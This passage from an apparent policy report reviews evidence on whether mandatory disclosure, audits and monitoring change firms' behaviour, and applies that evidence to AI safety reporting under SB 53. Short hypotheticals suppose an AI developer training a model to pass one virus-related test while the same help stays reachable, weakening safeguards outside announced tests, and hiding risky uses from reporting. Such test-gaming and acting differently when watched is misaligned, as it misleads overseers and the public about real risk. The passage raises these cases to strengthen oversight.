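
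One fewer violation per utility every 25 years would not show up in a small sample, but across some 21,000 utilities it means about 820 fewer violations a year. However, about two-fifths of the effect comes from violations rising at small utilities rather than falling at larger ones. If something other than disclosure caused more violations at small utilities in 1998, the estimate would wrongly include them in the effect of disclosure. Placebo tests for 1994 to 1997 showed no false effects, which makes a long-running divergence between small and larger utilities unlikely but can't rule out a shock in 1998.

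The national data don't support the idea that mailing made the difference. Baker and colleagues compared utilities that had to mail their reports with similar ones that only had to publish them, and found no significant effect. Using a second method, they found a small extra effect from mailing and none from online posting, though the first method had shown an effect from online posting. They conclude that requiring utilities to disclose at all probably mattered more than how they disclosed.

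The researchers also looked for readers whose pressure might explain the improvement, but didn't find them. Practically all the utilities are local monopolies, and even a household that switched completely to bottled water would cut its use of tap water by perhaps 3 per cent. If angry voters had forced the change, one might expect larger effects in richer, better educated or more Democratic counties, but the study found no consistent differences. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that utility managers learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes. The managers already knew about the violations, since they had been reporting them to the government for years. The improvement also lasted through all four years the study could observe, as one would expect if utilities had bought new equipment or changed their routines.

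This is encouraging for AI, where few outsiders read the reports. But the water law may have worked by making it more embarrassing to violate a binding federal standard, and SB 53 sets no such standard.

The study has other weaknesses. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health-based violations to the national database. The study also sorted utilities by their size in 2014 because earlier figures weren't available, though leaving out utilities near the 500-person line barely changed the result. Without the 4,147 utilities serving 10,000 people or more, the effect disappeared in the version that controls for size most flexibly, so these large utilities may account for much of the improvement.

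Utilities could also have improved the reported figures while making the water worse in some other way. Chlorine kills bacteria but creates chemicals that may cause cancer. The study found fewer bacterial violations and no increase in violations for the main group of these chemicals. But a utility could instead disinfect with ozone or chlorine dioxide, which create different by-products that had no federal limit until 2002. No data exist on how many utilities did this.

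### Greenhouse gases, and plants outside the rule

Since 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required about 8,000 American facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and it publishes the figures in a searchable database. The program sets no limit on emissions. Most of these facilities emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year, and most plants that emit less don't have to report.

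Tomar (2023) found that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published their emissions data. An earlier version of the study reported a 7.0 per cent decline, according to the business school magazine Cox Today, which also describes the design. Tomar compared American facilities with Canadian ones. The American facilities began reporting their emissions in 2010, but the public couldn't see the figures until 2012. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect.

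Tomar favors the explanation that managers used the database to compare themselves with their rivals. Companies that often looked up their peers' financial information made larger cuts (Tomar, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), and facilities' processes became more like those of their cleaner peers. The cuts were also larger in states whose senators favored climate policy, which suggests that some managers feared future legislation. If so, the effect of disclosure depended partly on the threat of stricter regulation.

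The comparison with Canada is the weak point of Tomar's study. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, point out that an earlier version of the study included only one year of data from before the program took effect (2010), and that the Canadian facilities were under a different reporting regime. One year of earlier data is not enough to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

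Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by studying power plants, whose emissions the government had already published for years in a form that was hard to use. Like the mine study, theirs therefore tests the effect of making available information more prominent. They followed 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018. In plants that had to report under the program, carbon dioxide per unit of electricity fell by about 7 per cent relative to plants that did not. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of 4 to 10 per cent.

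Cheaper gas could also explain the result, because gas prices fell over the same years and coal and oil plants in the program were more likely than those outside it to switch their main fuel. Yang and colleagues question why cheap gas would make a coal plant just above the reporting threshold more likely to switch than one just below it. Their question is reasonable, but they compared all reporting plants with all non-reporting plants, not only those near the threshold, and large plants may gain more than small ones from switching.

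Yang and colleagues also found that in companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants, the emission rate of the non-reporting plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent relative to similar plants of companies with nothing to report. The average emission rate across all of a company's plants did not fall significantly. In the journal version of the paper, they conclude that companies strategically shifted emissions to plants whose emissions the public couldn't easily see.

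The evidence for such a shift is weaker than it sounds, because about 93 per cent of the company-level observations belong to companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 observations for comparison. The estimated company-wide average is too uncertain to clearly distinguish no reduction from one of about 6 per cent. Companies also probably couldn't have hidden much pollution this way, because a plant below the threshold emits less than 25,000 tons a year, while a large coal plant emits millions. The possibility still matters for AI, because a developer that wants to avoid attention could keep its riskiest uses in-house, where SB 53 requires no public report.

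In a related study, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the American program reduced their emissions relative to their size but not in total. A company that becomes more efficient can still emit as much as before if it grows. Similarly, a safeguard that halves the risk from each use of an AI model doesn't reduce the total risk if people use the model twice as much.

Britain has required its listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020) estimated that these companies reduced their emissions by 14 to 18 per cent more than a comparison group. The version published a year later lowered the estimate to about 8 per cent. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and found a reduction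 of about 16 per cent. Both studies found a reduction, but 16 per cent is twice the other study's published estimate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Fracking, where others measured the damage

In most of these studies, the firms reported at least some of the outcomes themselves. Fracking offers a better check, because researchers could measure the pollution in rivers. Fracking companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas, and salty wastewater comes back up. Many American states have made them disclose their wells and the fluids they use. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) examines how concentrated the salts typical of fracking were in rivers and streams before and after these rules.

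The concentrations attributable to fracking fell by 9 to 14 per cent, or by 9 to 17 per cent in another version of the paper. Companies polluted less for each unit of oil or gas and spilled less wastewater, but did not drill significantly less. The improvement was larger in places with stronger local media and more activism, according to a 2025 summary by Bonetti and colleagues, which supports their view that public pressure caused it. Unlike the water utilities, the fracking companies seem to have had people reading their disclosures who could put pressure on them.

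States chose when to adopt these rules, and a state worried enough to require disclosure may also have tightened its inspections or wastewater rules in the same years. The study's great advantage is that it measures salt in rivers, which a company can't lower by leaving something out of a report. For most of the risks SB 53 covers, nobody can take such a measurement.

### When the published figure misleads

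Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, introduced in 1998, were for years the standard example of a disclosure rule that prevented harm. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined whether restaurant grades had reduced illness in Los Angeles. They used more years of data and better illness records, and the earlier result did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. They also found the same apparent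 effect in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

Diners may well have used the grades, and restaurants may have cleaned their kitchens because of them, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill no longer holds. This correction appeared 16 years after the original, famous result, and most of the other studies here have had less scrutiny.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards showing the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that no formula includes, so they could improve their rates either by operating more skilfully or by avoiding patients who were likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) used national records of elderly heart patients to compare the two states with others. It found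 that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. Overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, particularly the sickest.

A company can similarly neglect whatever it doesn't have to report. Jiang, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that when Chinese regulators required some listed companies to report their work against poverty, those companies spent more on that work but also polluted more. Two Chinese stock exchanges had earlier required a much broader report that also covered the environment. Christensen, Hail and Leuz describe a study which found that water pollution and sulphur dioxide fell in cities with more of the companies covered by that rule. Those companies' profits also fell. The breadth of the report may explain the difference in pollution, though the two rules differed in other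 ways.

An AI developer could likewise train its model to refuse the questions in one test about viruses. The published score would improve even if a determined user could still get the same help by asking differently.

### Frequent events and rare ones

In the more convincing successes among these studies, the outcome was frequent, countable and roughly comparable from place to place. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same in Ohio as in Texas, so managers can tell whether they are doing better than a rival. Researchers also need frequent events to detect any effect. The water study had 562,800 yearly observations, and about 7 per cent of them included a violation.

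An effect on catastrophes would be harder to detect. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a disclosure law cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 37 per cent without the law and 61 per cent with it, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years of data from developers under the law, and the same from developers outside it, to detect the halving by the usual statistical standards. With ten developers in each group, that would take 470 years.

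SB 53 has no proper comparison group, since any large American developer is likely to do business in California and so be covered by the law. Developers below its revenue threshold can't serve as one, because they have some of the same duties and too few companies are close to the threshold on either side.

Researchers could instead count more common failures, such as tests that a developer promised and then skipped, and see whether they become rarer. They would have to assume that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of a large one. The mining evidence can't confirm this, because the reductions of 11 and 13 per cent are in citations and injuries, most of which have nothing to do with explosions. A mine can prevent many falls and crushed fingers without improving the ventilation that keeps methane from building up.

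## Stock prices and long-run trends: the securities acts and the Toxics Release Inventory

Congress applied the first securities acts and the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to most large firms in their fields at once, so researchers have few comparison groups as useful as the small water utilities or the unlisted mines. Much of the research therefore looks at share prices on particular days or at totals over many years. Neither kind of evidence directly shows that a rule changed how firms behave, though supporters of disclosure often cite it.

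An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's share price, apart from whatever the whole market did that day. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use the standard method. They take about a year of daily prices from before the news and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then

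*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ the market's return, *α* the share's usual daily drift and *β* its usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose that a share has no drift and a *β* of 1.2. If the market rises by 1 per cent, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by 2 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −3.2 per cent, or a loss of $320 million for a company worth $10 billion.

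The method works only if researchers know when the news reached investors, and it misses whatever investors had already guessed. It also measures expected profits rather than safety. If a chemical company's shares fall when it publishes its emissions, investors may expect fines, lost customers or an expensive clean-up, but the plant is still emitting as much as it did the day before.

A long-run total, such as pounds of toxic releases, is closer to the outcome that matters than stock prices are. But it only allows a before-and-after comparison, with no group of firms outside the rule to compare against.

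### Did the securities acts help investors?

The Securities Act of 1933 covered new issues of shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 added regular reports from companies listed on stock exchanges. In 1964, the economist George Stigler questioned whether these laws had protected investors. He compared new shares sold between 1923 and 1928 with those sold between 1949 and 1955, tracking each group's performance relative to the market for five years. Without that adjustment, he would mostly have been comparing the Great Depression with the postwar boom. Buyers in the second period did not do significantly better than buyers in the first, and Stigler concluded that registration under the 1933 act had done little for them.

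Returns on new issues varied less after the law, so fewer buyers suffered very large losses. This could be a benefit of disclosure, or it could mean that fewer young, risky companies were selling shares to the public.

George Benston tested the 1934 act in 1973 with a better comparison. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had published their sales figures before the act required it, and others had not. If the newly required figures were valuable to investors, the second group's shares should have behaved differently afterwards. Benston found no measurable benefit. However, the act's penalties for false statements applied to both groups at the same time, so his test could miss any benefit from more trustworthy figures.

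In 1989, Carol Simon found that the 1933 act's effect on returns depended on where shares traded. The act made no clear difference to average returns on the New York Stock Exchange, which already had disclosure rules. On smaller exchanges, investors had overpaid for shares in newly public companies before the act, and this overpricing largely disappeared afterwards. Returns also became less varied in every group she studied. If AI disclosure works similarly, SB 53 will have less effect on developers that already published detailed system cards than on those that published little.

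Congress passed the acts in the middle of the Depression, which complicated all three studies. A stronger test became possible in 1964, when Congress extended the duties of listed companies to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). Listed companies had been under these duties for 30 years, so they could serve as a comparison group.

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, estimated that the over-the-counter companies most affected by the amendments gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent, relative to similar listed companies, from when the law was proposed until it took effect. They also found an abnormal return of about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. The second estimate is easier to trust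 because unrelated news has less time to affect prices in a few weeks than in the many months it took to pass the law.

In a shorter account of the work, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that these benefits substantially outweighed the cost of complying. Investors therefore seem to have valued the new duties. But the 1964 law also introduced rules on shareholder votes and trading by insiders, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of those rules from those of the financial reports. They also couldn't determine how much of the gain, if any, was a transfer from company insiders to other shareholders.

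This is good evidence that disclosure can help the people who read it, but all of these studies measured benefits to investors, either better returns or less fraud. None tested whether the companies injured fewer workers or polluted fewer rivers. Greenstone and colleagues think the 1964 law made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. Such managers might waste less money on themselves, but they might also spend less on safeguards that protect only strangers.

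### The fall in toxic releases

The TRI is about harm to strangers, and its headline figures look like a success. Reported releases fell by about 40 per cent between 1988 and 1999 and were lower still in recent years. The EPA counted 3.3 billion pounds from 21,669 facilities in 2023, 21 per cent less than ten years before. The decline has not been steady, though, as Borst (2025) reported in E&E News that the total rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

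No national record of these releases existed before the inventory, so nobody can check whether they were already falling. Even if every company reported accurately, the totals could have fallen for several reasons that have little to do with publicity.

Other regulation may explain part of the fall in reported releases. In 1990, Congress told the EPA to limit emissions of 189 toxic air pollutants, many of which were also on the TRI list. A company that installed a filter to meet the new limits would report lower releases even if nobody read its report. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui tried to separate the effect of disclosure from that of regulation by linking oil refineries' TRI reports to census data on the same refineries and using differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals. The results suggest that some of the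 refineries' reductions were a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants.

Reported releases also depend on what industry produces. EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes most of the decline between 2013 and 2022 to metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land. It warns that production levels and the composition of raw materials can affect the totals, so a mine might report less because it dug up less ore or because its ore contained less of a listed metal.

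Power plants had a similar effect on releases to air. According to the EPA (2025), the long decline in those releases came mainly from electric utilities emitting less hydrochloric and sulfuric acid. Utilities have to report only if they burn coal or oil, so a plant that switches entirely to natural gas drops out of the inventory and its remaining emissions are no longer counted. The switch does make the air cleaner, but the most likely reason for it is the price of gas.

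Changes in the reporting rules also affect the totals. In 1989, the EPA took sodium sulphate, a salt of low toxicity that factories had been releasing in huge amounts, off the list. In 1998, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe, it made several heavily polluting industries report for the first time. This more than doubled the national total without any increase in pollution. Analysts can correct for such changes by counting only the chemicals and industries that were covered throughout.

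Reporting thresholds are harder to correct for. A plant that uses a listed chemical as a cleaning solvent, for example, has to report it only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If all the solvent evaporates and the plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its actual releases fall by 6 per cent, but its reported releases fall to zero.

Companies can also replace one chemical with another. Suppose a factory releases 100,000 pounds of a listed solvent and switches to the same amount of an unlisted one. Its reported releases fall to zero, however harmful the new solvent is. If it switches instead to 20,000 pounds of a listed solvent that is ten times as toxic per pound, its reported releases fall by 80 per cent while their total toxicity doubles.

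Counts of the critical safety incidents that AI developers report will have the same problem. The number will probably change in 2027, when the New York and Illinois reporting duties begin and more employees learn what they have to report, even if the models become no more or less dangerous.

### Investors' reaction to the first data

Event studies can at least show whether anyone noticed the TRI figures, which the EPA first published in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that reporting companies' shares had negative abnormal returns on the day of publication, with an average loss of $4.1 million. Companies had known their own figures for months, so these returns reflected the reaction of outsiders. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that later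 reactions differed between three highly polluting industries.

A loss of $4.1 million is small for a large company and might not have changed what any plant did. But *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the inventory was published later reduced their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is better evidence than the national trend, because companies in the same industry mostly faced the same federal rules and changes in technology.

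This evidence still doesn't prove that the fall in share price caused the reductions. Investors may have marked down the companies they expected to have to clean up anyway, because of a coming lawsuit or a stricter permit.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a plant normally releases 100 tons a year but releases 150 in the first reporting year because of an accident. Investors are surprised and the company's shares fall. The next year the plant is back at 100 tons, a reduction of a third, although its managers have changed nothing. Companies with surprisingly bad first figures will tend to improve whether or not anybody reacts to those figures.

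The TRI studies make it plausible that publicity reduced pollution, but they can't be used to estimate by how much. The greenhouse gas and fracking studies had comparison groups, so they are a better guide to the size of such effects, and most of their estimates are much smaller than 40 per cent.

### Reputation depends on who was harmed

Share prices are more useful for measuring how much a company loses when it is caught doing wrong. Lost business would have to provide most of the deterrence for the largest AI developers, and event studies can show when that loss occurs.

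Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. A company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million. About $93 million of that is the share price falling to what it would have been with honest accounts, and about $33 million is the fines and lawsuits that investors expect. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining $253 million or so to lost reputation, since customers, suppliers and lenders will now offer the company worse terms.

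They calculate this reputational loss as a remainder, so it includes any error in the other two amounts. The sample contains only companies that were caught, and the authorities may have pursued the worst cases first. But the reputational loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, so even with a large error it would still be larger than the penalties.

The losses beyond legal penalties matter a great deal for deterrence. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, exposure took away that dollar and another $3.08, of which only $0.36 was legal penalties. If a company keeps the dollar unless it is exposed, the formula *d* × *S* > *G* implies that lying becomes unprofitable once the probability of exposure exceeds 1/4.08, or about 25 per cent. If legal penalties were the only further loss, the probability would have to exceed 1/1.36, or about 74 per cent.

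Companies that break environmental law don't seem to suffer the same loss of reputation. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that these companies' share prices fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when an allegation was first reported. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's value, while the share price fell by only 0.62 per cent. Even when the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, they could not distinguish the reputational loss from zero.

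*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the work, offers the explanation, consistent with the theory, that customers who don't bear the harm have little reason to leave. When an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms fishermen downstream, but its customers' metal parts are plated as well as before.

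The result held up when Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and then on newer ones. They found no significant reputational loss in either set. The average legal penalty in the newer cases was higher in dollars but lower relative to the companies' value.

Accounting fraud and pollution differ in more than whom they harm, so it helps to compare the two kinds of victim within one system. Armour and colleagues did this for companies punished by British financial regulators between 2001 and 2011. The regulators usually announced a case only when they announced the penalty, so investors learned of both on the same day. In the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products, its shares fell by an average of 2.62 per cent. In the 14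 cases where it had harmed outsiders, for instance by neglecting money-laundering checks, its shares rose by an average of 0.24 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

The second result rests on only fourteen cases, and given the study's margin of error, it is also compatible with an average loss of about 2 per cent. Some of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have seen as mere paperwork. Still, the British and American findings support the same conclusion.

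A false statement about whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon concerns harm to outsiders. If the environmental pattern applies, a developer caught making such a statement would lose roughly what it has to pay under the law, so the law would have to provide nearly all the deterrence. In the 2005 study, fines and damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

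AI developers may have more to lose than polluters, though. Karpoff and colleagues found in their accounting study that reputational losses were larger for companies that depend more on promises their partners can't enforce. A bank that sends confidential documents to an AI developer relies on such a promise, and if the developer lied about weapons tests, the bank might suspect it of other lies. Developers also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety and could easily find another job. But researchers found no general loss of reputation in the environmental cases, even though some of those also involved lies. The chemical company FMC, for example, was indicted in 1980 for giving the EPA false figures on its releases into a river.

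Investors could also influence developers. As Christensen and colleagues point out, some shareholders care about the harm a company does to others even when it costs the company nothing, and in 2020 a third of the money under professional management in the United States carried a "sustainable" label. More selfish investors would also care if they expected a disaster or a scandal over a safety report to lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Once a developer sells shares to the public, it can cheat its own investors by making a false safety claim, which makes the case more like those where reputation mattered. However, the investors would be reacting to the danger to their money rather than the danger to the public.

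## Checks of whether reported data were true, and experiments with auditors

A penalty for lying deters only companies that think they might be caught. Nobody knows how often an AI developer's false statements would be detected, but researchers have estimated detection rates in older fields. To do this, they need to compare a firm's reports with a source the firm doesn't control, such as an air monitor, a satellite or a suspicious new auditor.

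### Factory reports and air monitors

Factories may estimate the releases they report to the Toxics Release Inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Large reported drops in emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations.

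This only suggests false reporting, since a monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, so the study also tested the reported numbers themselves. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30 per cent of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). Steady growth, for example, produces the pattern. If a plant's releases grow by 10 per cent a year, they take about seven years to go from 100 tons to 200, but only about one year to go from 900 to 1,000, so far more of its yearly figures start with a 1 than with a 9. People who invent or guess numbers usually fail to reproduce the pattern.

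Where the monitors' readings had more low first digits than high ones, the plants' reports should have shown the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't distinguish a lie from a careless estimate or show which plants were at fault.

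Other checks were more favorable to the inventory. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, describe an audit of plants that had reported large changes in the program's early years. Changes in plant operations and production levels explained over 90 per cent of the reductions, so most of them were probably real, though some may have come from lower production rather than less pollution per product. Another study, however, found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. Minnesota searched for companies that had not reported and found many, but most were small polluters that hardly changed the totals.

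The EPA changed its oversight of lead emissions in 2001. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), which also used Benford's law, found that plants' lead figures became significantly more accurate afterwards.

### Monitors with a published timetable

Accurate readings can still mislead if the people being measured know when it will happen. Many American air monitors run only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to check air quality on the other five days.

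Pollution is monitored every six days, but traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week, so over time the monitored days fall equally often on each day of the week. Hardly anything except the monitoring schedule repeats every six days, so a six-day pattern in pollution is probably a response to the schedule.

The satellite detected an average of 1.6 per cent less particle pollution near these one-day-in-six monitors on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the federal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed. The satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, not the air at ground level over 24 hours, but this shouldn't create a difference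 between monitored days and other days.

Local governments may have helped cause the gap, since they face federal penalties if their county exceeds the limit. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) also presents evidence that some local governments strategically shut down monitors when they expect bad air.

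Daily monitoring would prevent gaming of the six-day schedule and cost little. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 on a daily one, so switching roughly 600 sites would add about $12 million a year. Some sites still take readings only every three, six or 12 days, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025).

An AI developer that knows when and how outsiders will test its model could strengthen the model's safeguards only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions controls. Every number in the system card would be correct, but the safeguards would be weaker in ordinary use.

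### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal destroyed Andersen's reputation that autumn. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers were looking for them too.

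Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared Andersen's former clients with companies that had kept their auditors. If the same share of companies in both groups, *f*, had committed fraud before the scandal, and the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then the share of those clients caught is *f*. Among the other companies, the share caught is *f* × *c*, where *c* is the normal chance of detection. Dividing the second share by the first gives *c*, whatever the value of *f*.

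This calculation gives a detection rate of 29 per cent for frauds that auditors brought to light, but it rests on only 21 cases. The published figures imply that about 7 were among the 353 former Andersen clients and 14 among the 2,404 other companies. Two fewer cases at the former clients would have raised the estimate to 41 per cent. The corrections of past accounts are more solid evidence, because there were 168 of them, and they give a similar rate of 34 per cent. The best combined estimate is that about a third of frauds come to light, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 per cent.

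In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that was later caught. If only a third of frauds are caught, about 10 per cent of these companies were committing one. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before a court could rule on their intent.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were not already more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than a third. But the new auditors may also have been so suspicious that they treated borderline accounting as wrong, which would make the method exaggerate how much fraud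 normally stays hidden.

Karpoff and colleagues estimate that falsifying accounts becomes unprofitable for a company once the chance of exposure exceeds about 25 per cent, so a detection rate of a third should already deter a company that considers only its own profit. But Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own little of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even when this loses the company money. The same problem weakens SB 53's civil penalties, because the company pays them and the executive who approved the false statement may not.

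Listed companies also have outside auditors, and lawyers routinely look for false statements to sue over when a large company's share price drops. If all of them together catch only a third of frauds, it would be optimistic to expect a higher detection rate for system cards.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Outside auditors could check what companies report, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one known to be lenient may gain new ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomized trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

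Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. As a safeguard, auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. An audit firm also could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

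Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At the average price, auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

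- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

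Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants did not expect the checks. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of the plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously good, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of the plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

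Under the new system, that figure fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new rules, which rules out the possibility that the new system had merely attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. For particles, auditors still put 39 per cent of plants just under the limit, while the re-checks found only 14 per cent there.

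Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured their pollution at 0.21 standard deviations below the other group's, on average. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30, which indicates how far above the limit many plants were.

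The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations and also had high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, and almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The audits therefore seem to have improved conduct where an honest report led to a serious penalty.

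The trial can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under that system got all of the parts together, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after a college re-checked one of their plants. A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings.

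Two years may also be too short for plants to find ways around the new rules, such as bribing the people who do the re-checks. In China, the government assigned outside firms to run cities' air monitors, and some of these firms then won other contracts from the same cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found a clear drop in air pollution around the time these contracts were signed. So random assignment may not be enough if the inspected party can still give the inspector other business.

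### Who picks, pays and re-checks the auditors of AI

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

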